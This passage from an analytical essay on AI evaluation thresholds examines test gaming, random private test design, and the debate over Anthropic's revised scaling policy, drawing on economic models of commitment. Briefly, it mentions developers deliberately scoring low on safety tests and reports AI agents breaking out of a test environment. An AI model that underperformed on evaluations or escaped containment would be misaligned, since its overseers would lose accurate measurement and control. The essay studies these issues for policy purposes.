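| Promises 0.59, then breaks the promise once | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The evaluator does better by promising to give developers' scores a weight of 0.59 rather than 0.68, because developers then game less. But less gaming makes the scores more reliable, so once they are in, the evaluator would prefer a weight of 0.74. The promise is therefore time-inconsistent. Developers who don't believe it will game more, and the evaluator will end up back at 0.68.

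Keeping the promise reduces the error by only about 9% in this example. Frankel and Kartik show that the reduction can be much larger when the developers with the lowest true scores are also the best at gaming.

Their advice can reverse if the evaluator values the effort that goes into raising a score. If training towards a safety test also makes a model safer in ordinary use, the evaluator may want to encourage that training by reacting more strongly. The advice can also reverse if the evaluator wants to know about gaming ability itself. In the example above, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator wants to measure.

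Frankel and Kartik consider only rules under which the decision changes in proportion to the score, so a cut-off doesn't fit their theory well. Under a cut-off, most differences between scores have no effect, but a small difference around the cut-off has a large one. An evaluator could soften this effect by phasing in duties as scores rise. It could also rely more on evidence that is hard to manipulate, which Frankel and Kartik recommend when several kinds of data are available. For AI, this might mean giving an outsider's test more weight than the developer's own.

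### When a softer pass mark helps both sides

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023) study pass marks in *Testing under information manipulation*, which models a manager who must hire or reject a candidate who is either fit or unfit for the job. The candidate knows which, but the manager sees only a test result that depends partly on luck. Candidates can put effort into preparing for the test, which raises their likely score without making them fitter for the job. One of the paper's examples is a pilot who learns to mask mental health symptoms in a psychological test.

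The manager announces the pass mark before the candidate prepares. A *soft* pass mark is lower than the one the manager would choose afterwards, and a *harsh* one is higher.

Unfit candidates prepare most when the pass mark is in the middle of the range. If it is very low, they hardly need to prepare, and if it is very high, preparation probably won't be enough. In one of the paper's examples, an unfit candidate's preparation is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is a pass mark between 0 and 1, so preparation peaks when *s* is 0.5. The manager can discourage it by moving the pass mark up or down from the middle.

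The better direction depends on how common unfit candidates are and how much harm they do. Suppose that in a version of this example there are seven unfit candidates for every ten fit ones, and only the unfit ones prepare.

| How the manager sees the two mistakes | Pass mark without a commitment | Pass mark with a commitment | Who gains from the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring an unfit candidate is as bad as rejecting a fit one | 0.22 | 0.18 | The manager and the candidates |
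| Hiring an unfit candidate is twice as bad | 0.88 | 0.92 | Only the manager |

In the first case, the lower pass mark reduces unfit candidates' preparation by about a sixth. Candidates gain because the mark is easier to meet. The manager gains only slightly, as the share of wrong decisions falls from 39.6% to 39.5%.

An AI evaluator is more likely to be in the second position, since most people would consider releasing a dangerous model far worse than delaying a safe one. A softer standard is therefore most likely to suit both sides when the evaluator is already fairly sure a model is safe, or when a mistake would do little harm.

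The pattern reverses if whoever sets the threshold cares more about how safe developers respond. Suppose safe developers need to do a lot of work to demonstrate that their models are safe, while unsafe developers can't do much to improve their results. A more lenient threshold can then help both sides when most models are likely to be unsafe, because it encourages safe developers to do that work.

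Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun explain that a manager can't reject people for scoring too high, because someone who knows the answers can always get some wrong on purpose. A developer worried about the ratchet effect could do the same on a safety test.

### Rewarding abilities that are not on the list

An evaluator can also change the test itself. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) looks for the best test when someone seeking approval can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. Frankel and Kartik cite an earlier version of the paper as a source on the benefits of noisy tests.

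*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, applies randomness to AI tests. In the paper's game, an evaluator first announces how it will choose the test tasks and calculate the score. A developer then builds a model, and the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society, but it knows only some of those tasks, and the developer may know others.

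Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed list of attacks that a model should resist, all of them in English. The developer will build whichever model scores best on that list. It has no reason to protect the model against attacks in Swahili if doing so would take effort away from the English ones. Truong and colleagues prove that no published, fixed test can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. However the evaluator calculates the score, an unlisted task could make a different model better.

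Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list private and draws one task from it at random. The developer then prepares for whatever it thinks might be on the list. If it believes the list could include attacks in Swahili, it will prepare for them even if the evaluator has never thought of them. The method therefore works partly because developers may overestimate what the evaluator knows.

The loss to society depends on how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' true importance. Truong and colleagues show that society loses at most 4*BD* compared with the best possible model. Here, *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and *D* is the largest gap between the probability that the developer gives to any group of tasks and that group's true importance. The loss is at most 0.2*B* if *D* is 0.05, and zero if the developer's beliefs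 are exactly right.

This result assumes that the developer wants the highest average score, but when there is a pass mark, it may only want to pass. Suppose the evaluator tests one of three tasks, chosen at random, with a pass mark of 60, and the developer has 120 points to divide among the tasks. If it divides them evenly, it scores 40 on every task and always fails, but if it puts 60 into each of two tasks, it passes two times out of three. Choosing tasks at random may therefore not be enough to stop a developer from neglecting some abilities.

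### How repeated tests leak

A score based on one task also depends heavily on luck. If a model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its score on a single random task has the same standard deviation. Averaging over 16 tasks drawn at random from a long list reduces it to about 5 points, and averaging over 100 reduces it to about 2, so a developer is less likely to fail because of an unlucky draw.

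But Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees the tasks after each round. The more tasks it sees, the better it can tell what the evaluator tests for and what the evaluator leaves out. After many rounds without an attack in Swahili, the developer will conclude that it can safely ignore such attacks.

If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *F* tasks in all, the loss is at most

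4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *F*).

The fraction is the weight the developer gives to the tasks it has seen rather than to its initial belief. The developer knows of every task and starts with a correct belief about how much each one matters, so at first it has no reason to specialise. The formula gives that initial belief the same weight as *F* observed tasks. A developer that held the belief less firmly would learn faster, and the loss could be greater than the formula allows.

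With 1,000 tasks in all, the bound grows as follows:

| Tasks per round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004*B* | 0.04*B* | 0.12*B* |
| 10 | 0.04*B* | 0.36*B* | 0.92*B* |
| 100 | 0.36*B* | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The loss can't exceed *B*, because no two models differ by more than that on any task. The formula is therefore informative only while *kt* is below *F*/3, or about 333 tasks in this example. With 10 tasks a round, the evaluator reaches that point after 33 rounds. After that, the theorem no longer rules out the developer producing the worst possible result for society, though this won't necessarily happen.

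The evaluator can slow the leak by adding tasks the test has been missing. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these through reports of failures in real use and audits of the test's coverage. As the test changes, what the developer learned in earlier rounds becomes less useful. If the evaluator updates a tenth of the test each round and draws 10 tasks, the developer's useful knowledge levels off at roughly 100 tasks, the same as from ten rounds of an unchanged test. The bound then stays at about 0.36*B* however many rounds follow. If the updates also bring the test closer to what matters to society, the loss can eventually fall.

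Truong and colleagues also derive the best number of tasks per round, but their formula gives equal weight to noise and loss to society. With 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the test changing each round, and scores from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives about two tasks. A regulator could hardly stop a release based on two tasks, so it would probably have to use more tasks and accept more leakage to get a more reliable score.

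### A simulation with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of questions for testing AI models. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. From these they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among all eight skills.

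When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the skills they covered, and publishing more tasks didn't help. When the evaluator instead used a random private test, a developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough training tasks of its own came close to the best result for society, while one that knew about only a few skills did much worse. A private test can't give a developer a reason to work on a skill that neither side has thought of.

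The researchers then simulated 200 rounds. Without updates to the test, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With updates, the loss rose at first and then fell, and faster updates kept it lower. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the test slowly. Truong and colleagues say many AI benchmarks do this by default.

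The questions and the AI systems' answers were real, but the theoretical model determined the developer's behaviour. The simulation therefore confirms that the theory is coherent when applied to a realistic set of tasks, but not that AI companies would respond this way. Tests are also slow to update. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

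### New questions with the same pass mark

When developers have learned a test, an evaluator can replace the questions without changing the pass mark. A developer that scores 80 when the pass mark is 60 then knows that the next test will have different questions but will still require only 60. Training towards the old questions becomes less useful, and a good result doesn't raise the pass mark.

This promise only helps if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. An evaluator could tighten the threshold by leaving the pass mark at 60 and writing harder questions. Developers would have the same reason to hold back as if the evaluator had raised the pass mark, and the tightening would be harder to prove.

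An evaluator can check by giving both sets of questions to the same group of existing models. Suppose they average 70 on the old set and 62 on the new one. The new questions may be 8 points harder, in which case the evaluator should lower the pass mark to compensate. Developers will prefer this explanation. A suspicious evaluator will prefer the explanation that the models did well on the old set because their developers had trained them towards it. In that case, the new set is no harder, and the lower scores are more accurate.

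Models built before anyone outside had seen the old questions would give a fairer comparison of the old and new questions, although they may be too weak to be much use in judging questions meant for current models. The evaluator could also keep some old questions secret and include them in every new test. If models do as well as before on the secret questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. An independent body would have to see both sets to confirm this, which creates another way for the questions to leak.

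The difficulty of new and old questions is easiest to compare when they are of the same kind. New questions of the same kind prevent a developer from memorising answers, but they don't stop it from learning which abilities the evaluator tests. Under Truong and colleagues' theory, preventing that requires new kinds of task. If an evaluator replaces half of an English-only test with attacks in Swahili, a model that used to score 70 might score 50 because its developer had neglected Swahili. Comparing the new questions with the old ones can't then establish whether a pass mark of 60 still requires the same level of safety.

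## The case for fixed thresholds and the case for revising them

Even keeping a threshold at the same level takes judgment once the test has changed. People disagree about how freely a standard-setter should change the threshold itself. The fullest public debate followed Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge, so it concerns a developer that loosened its own rules, though parts of it also apply to an outside body that tightens rules for others.

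### Reasons to fix a threshold in advance

A developer that can count on next year's threshold staying the same has more reason to invest in safety and to report good results. Anthropic's experience suggests that a stated requirement can change priorities across a company. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on certain weapons questions better than they would have without the policy. Researchers prioritized the necessary filters largely because of the policy. Keeping the filters running also required help from the teams that manage production systems, customer complaints and outside platforms, and many of those teams had other priorities.

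But Karnofsky attributes employees' motivation to a public goal that the company's leaders supported, not to a belief that nobody could change the rule. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters achieved much. He estimates that about ten hours of effort is enough to jailbreak any model, though he admits he spent only about five hours on the question. Even if Karnofsky is right about motivation, he is describing employees, who can ask their managers what the company intends. A developer knows less about a regulator's intentions and has more need of a rule it can count on.

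Discretion also invites motivated reasoning. A company that can reconsider its threshold when a model reaches it will be thinking about the launch as well as the danger. Karnofsky accepts that this worry is fair, but a fixed threshold can shift the motivated reasoning to the judgment of whether a model has reached it. Staff who can't change the threshold have a reason to find that the model falls short of it, and he felt that pressure himself.

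Outsiders can at least argue about a stated threshold. When METR calculated that Anthropic's AI research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, readers could see how close this was to the threshold of 2. Chris Painter of METR worries that a lack of such thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

Another reason to fix thresholds in advance is that people argue more fairly before they know the result. Suppose experts disagree about whether the cut-off for a dangerous ability should be 50 or 60. Before the test, they can discuss how dangerous each level is. Once a model has scored 55, every argument for 60 is also an argument for releasing the model. This is why Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold at the design stage.

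The same researchers say that listing every threat beforehand is usually impossible, and they recommend refining the list repeatedly. The two recommendations are compatible if the standard-setter makes changes between rounds and applies them only to untested models. But developers release similar models within months of each other, so a result for one model reveals a lot about the next. Even if the standard-setter sets a threshold before a particular model is tested, it may already have most of the relevant evidence.

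### Reasons to keep a threshold open to revision

Early thresholds are guesses. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that precise thresholds proved extremely hard to specify years in advance, and that early versions of Anthropic's policy were ambiguous on points that could decide what the company had to do. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic arrived at the required safeguards by reasoning abstractly about what would make the risk low, with little regard for what it could achieve.

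One reply is that people who have to guess should promise less. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky partly agrees. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had viewed later changes the way his critics do. So the difficulty of guessing is at least as good a reason to make modest promises as to allow ambitious ones to be revised.

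Results can also reveal dangers that nobody foresaw. OpenAI did not expect its agents to break out of a test environment in July 2026. If its containment rules had been fixed, it would have had to keep relying on rules that had just failed, and hardly anyone would defend that. The usual objection to revising thresholds is that standard-setters who want a stricter rule can always point to some new danger.

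A standard-setter can address this by tightening thresholds only in response to evidence of danger. If a model breaks out of containment, that is a reason to require stricter containment at every company. A score of 80 on a safety test is not a reason to tighten the threshold, because it shows only that one developer could do better than the rule requires. Outsiders would still have to trust the standard-setter's account of the evidence.

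A bad fixed rule may also lead people to follow its wording and forget its purpose. Karnofsky describes some confusion over what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some people thought Anthropic had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard was lower, and Anthropic would probably have met that version without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The company put much of its effort into a few such measures, and he worries that it neglected many small, ordinary improvements.

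Vague goals are even easier to satisfy on paper. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but Karnofsky concedes that the wording does little to ensure that either is good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and pressure those that publish poor ones. How well this works depends on how much the public cares about the risks.

### Karnofsky's defence of flexible goals

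Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword". It makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it has predicted badly. A company should therefore commit itself only where it is confident the promise will still make sense. Karnofsky thinks it could be right for one company to pause alone in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can write down what they are, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence others would believe.

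He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and says he runs five kilometres faster when he is trying for a personal record than when he is trying for a world record. Anthropic turned out to be able to protect against jailbreaks but not against state-backed thieves. For the latter, it had to choose between measures that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements, hoping that the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic can change the goals in its new roadmap, but it says it will try not to lower them just because it failed to meet them.

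Karnofsky's case against promising to pause centers on a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. The original plan for safety frameworks relied on these two points being close together, so that a company that had to stop could also persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks they may be far apart. A company that paused in between would have little evidence to show. He expects it would look alarmist, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

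Suppose a company can rule out serious danger when a model scores below 40 on some test, but can convince sceptics of the danger only when it scores above 80. A threshold of 40 would impose costly safeguards on many models that may be harmless, while a threshold of 80 would exempt many that may be dangerous. More research could narrow the gap between the two scores.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that one company's pause would persuade governments, but no reason to think that models in it are safe enough. Anyone who believes developers should have to demonstrate safety will want that duty to start at 40, whether or not sceptics are convinced.

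### What the critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now has only statements of intent, because a company that drops its promises when it changes its mind was never committed to them. Habryka similarly argues that a company experimenting with different commitments to see which work best has not made a firm one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, argues that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances become unfavourable.

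Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that Anthropic benefited from the old policy. He says the company and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas disputes parts of this but accepts that the policy helped with recruitment, and that he and other employees showed poor judgment in making the promises sound firmer than they were.

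Some people ask what a promise is worth if Anthropic can revise it at any time. Karnofsky replies that this revision took him about a year of effort. He wants revisions to remain somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one was. He also wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening commitments.

Mowshowitz points out that people enforced the policy through public anger. If no court will enforce a promise, most of the penalty for breaking it comes from other people's reactions. A company that expected no anger over a well-explained change could drop almost any promise, because companies can usually write a good explanation. But if people get as angry about honest corrections as about evasions, companies will leave bad rules in place.

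The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. Habryka wants the company to stop scaling up its models, but he doesn't think the old policy is a good reason to stop. Both think a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right. This is reasonable, because otherwise nobody would believe the company's next promise. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the pledge, which is a reason for milder consequences than a last-minute reversal would deserve.

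### GovAI's qualified approval

Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, disliked the new policy at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and honoured it, which in the company's view would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty is better than a promise the company won't keep.

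Williams and Freund approve only in part. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They also list promises Anthropic could have made with little difficulty, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would be easier to keep than a capability threshold, because a company can promise a minimum budget without guessing where danger begins.

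### When an outside body tightens the rule

The argument from reliance is stronger when a regulator tightens a threshold for developers than when a developer changes its own pledge. The people who had relied on Anthropic's pledge were mainly employees, critics and officials. A developer that trusts a regulator may have spent heavily on safety work and revealed what it can do, and it can't undo either.

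Motivated reasoning probably pushes a regulator toward stricter rules and a company toward milder ones. A regulator loses no revenue when it delays a model, and the public is likely to blame it more for an accident than for a late product, so it may accept weak arguments for a stricter rule. Lobbying could push the regulator toward milder rules.

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its policy was that competitors would carry on while it paused. That reason matters less for a regulator, which can bind all the companies in its jurisdiction at once, though it can't bind those abroad.

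The arguments for revision still apply when a regulator sets the thresholds, and some may become stronger. A regulator usually knows less about a model than its developer does, so its early thresholds are more likely to be wrong. The developer's staff may also care less about the purpose of a rule they didn't write. And a regulator that wants to tighten a threshold will often be in Karnofsky's grey zone, unable to prove that anything is dangerous.

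The critics object to promises that can be rewritten by whoever made them, and this objection applies to regulators too. If a regulator can change a threshold whenever it likes, announcing that it won't does not bind it. It might do better to admit this, as Williams and Freund think Anthropic was right to do. For example, it could announce that the pass mark will rise by two points a year for every developer, regardless of their scores.

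### Freedom within limits

Economists have studied how much freedom to give someone who is tempted to misuse it but knows things that others don't. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that is tempted to create surprise inflation but has private information about the economy. Without private information, the bank would need no freedom, because a rule could state in advance how it must respond to every published figure. In the 2003 working-paper version, they showed that under fairly general conditions, the best policy for a bank with private information is to cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate up to the cap. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be, until the bank has no freedom left.

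Their simplest example also works for a regulator that decides how far to tighten a safety standard. Let *t* be the amount by which it tightens, *e* the amount that developers expected, and *r* the amount that its private information about the danger would justify. The regulator wants to minimise

(*T* + *e* − *t*)² + (*t* − *r*)².

Here, *T* is the safety shortfall that remains when the regulator tightens the standard by exactly as much as developers expected. The regulator can reduce this shortfall by tightening more than they expected, so a larger *T* means a stronger temptation to do so. The second term is the cost of setting the standard too high or too low for the danger.

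A regulator with complete freedom tightens by *T* + *r*/2, where a negative *r* means the regulator has learned that the danger is smaller than it thought. If *r* is zero on average, developers come to expect tightening of *T*, so on average the tightening no longer surprises them and the standard is too strict. The table shows the average loss under different rules if *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3.

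| Temptation (*T*) | Best cap on tightening | Loss if the standard never changes | Loss with the best cap | Loss with complete freedom | Loss if everyone can check the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 |

When the temptation is weak, giving the regulator complete freedom is better than a standard that never changes, and a cap is better than both. When the temptation is strong, the regulator should have no freedom. The last column assumes that developers can see the same evidence as the regulator, so the regulator can make a believable promise about how it will respond to each finding.

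A similar model fits developers that are tempted to loosen their own rules. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and who doesn't know in advance which years will bring good reasons to spend more. The person should keep every option open if uncertainty is the only problem, and commit to an exact plan if temptation is. When both are present, the best rule is often to require a minimum level of savings and let the person choose freely above it.

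Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of these results and showed that the best plan can also include deliberate waste. For an AI company, this waste might be a slow, tedious procedure for amending its policy. The procedure produces nothing useful itself, but it discourages changes that aren't worth the trouble, much like the friction that Karnofsky wants to keep.

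Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy looks a little like a minimum-savings rule, with the ASL-3 protections as the minimum. A minimum only helps if it sometimes stops people from doing what they are tempted to do. Anthropic had already paid for these protections and is more tempted to put off the more expensive ones that would come next, and it can also amend the minimum.

### When freedom is worth its price

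The value of being free to tighten a threshold depends on how likely an unforeseen danger is and how much harm it would do. Suppose this freedom costs 20 units a round because developers who fear a stricter standard report less. It also lets the regulator prevent a harm of 1,000 units, which would otherwise occur with probability *q*. The freedom is worth having if

1,000*q* > 20,

so *q* must be greater than 2%. If *q* is 1%, the regulator gives up 20 units to save an average of 10 and should keep the threshold fixed. If *q* is 5%, it saves an average of 50 and should keep its freedom.

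The break-even probability falls as the possible harm grows, from 20% for a harm of 100 units to 0.02% for a harm of 100,000 units. It therefore makes sense to give a regulator more freedom over thresholds for biological weapons than over thresholds for minor misuse, even if developers hold back equally in both cases.

This calculation probably slightly overstates the benefit of letting the regulator revise the threshold, because the regulator may learn about new dangers from the same reports that developers are withholding. If it notices only half of the dangers in time, the freedom to revise prevents an average of 500*q* units of harm, and the break-even probability doubles to 4%. Nobody can precisely measure such small probabilities for events that have never happened. Two reasonable people who put *q* at 1% and 5% will disagree about whether to fix the threshold, and test results may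 not resolve their disagreement.

### Exceptions that others can check

A regulator could compromise between a fixed threshold and complete freedom to revise it by promising to change the threshold only if an independent body confirms a specific new danger. Developers would then know that a good safety score could not by itself lead to a stricter standard, so they would have no reason to hide it.

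*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a rule of this kind. In its model, someone who is better informed but biased can act freely up to a limit, and can exceed it only after an audit confirms a good reason. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best possible rule. The audits also restrain people who stay below the limit, because they can't get more freedom by pretending to have an exceptional reason. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in world trade rules, which let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to verify their circumstances before exceeding it.

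Suppose *q* is 5%, an audit costs 40 units, and the regulator asks for one in every ten rounds. Audits then cost 4 units a round on average.

| Rule | Lost reporting | Expected harm | Audits | Total cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Complete freedom to tighten | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Exception that others can check | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exception that nobody can check, at worst | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

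If nobody can check the exception, developers can't tell whether the regulator has found a new danger or just wants higher scores. They hold back as much as they would if the regulator could change thresholds freely, a loss of 20 units. At best, the regulator still prevents the harm, and the exception is no better than having no rule. At worst, the regulator can't act on a real danger because it has no evidence that would convince a court or a minister, and the harm occurs in addition to the 20-unit loss.

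Whether the condition in Anthropic's old escape clause had been met was hard to verify, because it depended on how well competitors protected their models. Karnofsky says that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what protections its competitors have, and often how capable their unreleased models are. Outsiders would have had even more trouble checking.

Halac and Yared assume that an audit always reveals the truth, which is too optimistic for AI. In the earlier grey-zone example, an auditor could confirm that a model was dangerous only if it scored above 80. If the exception required proof of danger, the regulator could do nothing about models that scored between 40 and 80. If it required only that nobody could show the risk was low, the regulator could act on any score from 40 up, but it would tighten the standard more often, sometimes because of harmless models. Developers would still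 have no reason to hide good safety results, as long as the stricter standard applied to every developer. But they would have more reason to hide a dangerous ability that might trigger the exception.

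## Ways to make a threshold commitment credible

Any promise about a threshold needs someone to enforce it. If a regulator may tighten a threshold only after an independent body confirms a new danger, someone still has to stop it from tightening the threshold without confirmation. The same is true of a developer's promise not to loosen its own threshold. Breaking the promise has to leave the standard-setter worse off. Developers can ensure this by cooperating less, courts by striking down the change, and outside bodies by refusing an approval that the standard-setter needs.

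### Reputation

An evaluator that expects to test the same developers many times may keep its promise just to continue getting good results. Suppose the two-round example continues indefinitely. An evaluator that leaves the standard at 60 gets the 80 points developers voluntarily score each round. If it breaks its promise and requires 90, it gets 90 points once. After that, developers show no more than they have to, and the evaluator gets 60 points a round.

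Breaking the promise therefore gains the evaluator 10 points now and loses it 20 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, the later losses are worth 20(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), or 20*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping its word pays when

20*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10,

which means that *d* must be at least 1/3. At *d* = 0.5, the later losses are worth 20 points and the evaluator keeps its promise. At *d* = 0.2, they are worth only 5, and it takes the 10.

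Most institutions probably care about next year at least a third as much as this year, which is enough to meet the condition if there will always be another round. But if everyone knows which round is the last, the evaluator has no reputation to protect in that round and will demand 90 from any developer that has shown 80. Developers foresee this and hold back in the round before. The evaluator then has nothing to lose by breaking its promise earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. A testing programme with three years of funding could have this problem from the start.

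A change of government has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator would value the next round at 0.9 if it were sure to remain in charge, but it has a 65% chance of being replaced. If it doesn't care what happens to its successor, the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32, which is just too low. Developers may also expect the successor to ignore the promise, in which case they will hold back whatever the present evaluator does.

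Reputation is a weaker reason to keep the promise when the danger is grave, because the evaluator gains more by breaking it. If tightening the threshold gains the evaluator *g* points instead of 10, *d* must be at least *g*/(*g* + 20) for the evaluator to keep its promise.

| Gain from breaking the promise once | Lowest *d* at which keeping it pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 180 | 0.90 |
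| 980 | 0.98 |

Almost any evaluator would break a threshold commitment to gain 980 points, and most people would want it to if the danger were real. Developers can therefore rely on a regulator's reputation for reassurance about small, opportunistic changes, but not about what it will do in an emergency.

Developers also have to notice a broken promise and remember it. If they notice only half the time, perhaps because the evaluator writes harder questions without changing the pass mark, *d* must be at least 1/2. It must also be at least 1/2 if they always notice but forgive the evaluator after one round. If developers distrust the evaluator from the beginning, they will show only 60, and the evaluator will have no reputation to lose.

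Penalties can support a promise when people's memory of it is not enough. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race between AI developers in which working safely is slower and more expensive, but working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers in the model work unsafely when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, although they would be better off as a group if they all worked safely.

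Penalizing all unsafe work can correct this, but it also slows developers when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise to work safely. Other developers or an outside institution then punish only those that break their promise. In the researchers' simulations, this produced good outcomes at low, medium and high levels of risk. Some of the simulated developers work safely only if their competitor makes the same promise, much like Anthropic under version 3.0 of its policy.

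The model includes only harm to the developers themselves. If it also included harm to the public, fewer risks would be worth taking for the sake of speed, and letting developers make no commitment would look less attractive.

### Revision dates announced in advance

A standard-setter can promise not to change a threshold before a stated date. A developer can challenge an early change in court if the date is set in law, but has to rely on the standard-setter's reputation if the date is only announced. In either case, the standard-setter has to keep the threshold until that date, even if it turns out to be a bad one.

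The delay gives developers time to benefit from a good result. Suppose the evaluator in the two-round example must wait *n* rounds before it can tighten the standard, and one more round follows the review. A developer that scores 80 from the start gains 2 in each of the first *n* rounds and loses 5 in the last, for a total of 2*n* − 5. One that hides its ability until the last round gains 2 in total. Reporting the ability early is better for the developer only if *n* is at least 4. A promise to wait two rounds would restrict the evaluator without changing what the developer reports.

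Announcing the new values along with the dates is a stronger commitment than announcing only the dates, because a good result can't affect the next threshold. But the standard-setter has to guess several years in advance what the threshold should be.

A regulator can also promise only to announce its decision early. Choi describes how the United States Air Force used to wait until pilots had completed ten years of required service before telling them what rewards they would get for staying. Many had decided years earlier to leave. In 2023, the Air Force announced that it would tell pilots its decision when they had one to three years of required service left. A regulator could similarly announce next year's threshold before developers begin the training runs it will affect.

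In Choi's model, an employer who is tempted to hide bad news from a worker can partly solve the problem by sometimes promoting the worker without review. A regulator could similarly leave the threshold unchanged in some years, whatever it has learned. This would be hard to defend if the threshold is supposed to prevent a catastrophe.

Carmakers already work with a published timetable for stricter safety requirements. Euro NCAP, an independent European programme that rates the safety of new cars from zero to five stars, announces its requirements years ahead. It introduced a new rating scheme in 2026 and plans to update it every three years. The requirements apply to every manufacturer, so building a safer car doesn't subject a company to a tougher test than its competitors face. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017, which shows how much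 stricter the requirements had become.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. A carmaker can sell a car with no stars if it passes the separate legal tests, so Euro NCAP can afford to wait for its next scheduled update. Waiting is riskier when a threshold decides whether a company may release a dangerous model. Cars also take years to design, while AI developers release new models every few months, so a three-year timetable would cover several generations of models.

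### Limits on how far a threshold can move

A standard-setter that wants to respond to recent results can promise to change its thresholds only gradually. Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover mainly to older Americans, has such a rule. The federal agency that runs it, CMS, rates insurers' plans from one to five stars and pays a bonus for those with at least four. For most measures, CMS sorts the plans' scores into groups after the data arrive and sets the cut points between the groups. Insurers therefore don't know during the year exactly how well a plan must do to earn four stars.

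Since the 2023 ratings, CMS has limited how far most of these cut points can move in a year. For a measure on a scale from 0 to 100, the limit is five points, so a four-star cut point of 70 can't rise above 75 the next year.

Insurers have enforced this limit in court. When CMS adopted a new way of removing outliers for the 2024 ratings, it recalculated the 2023 cut points as if the new method had already applied, and measured the permitted movement from those figures. In June 2024, a federal court ruled that CMS should have started from the cut points it had actually used, and the agency recalculated the ratings. A limit on how far a threshold can move is easier to evade if the rule doesn't clearly state the starting point.

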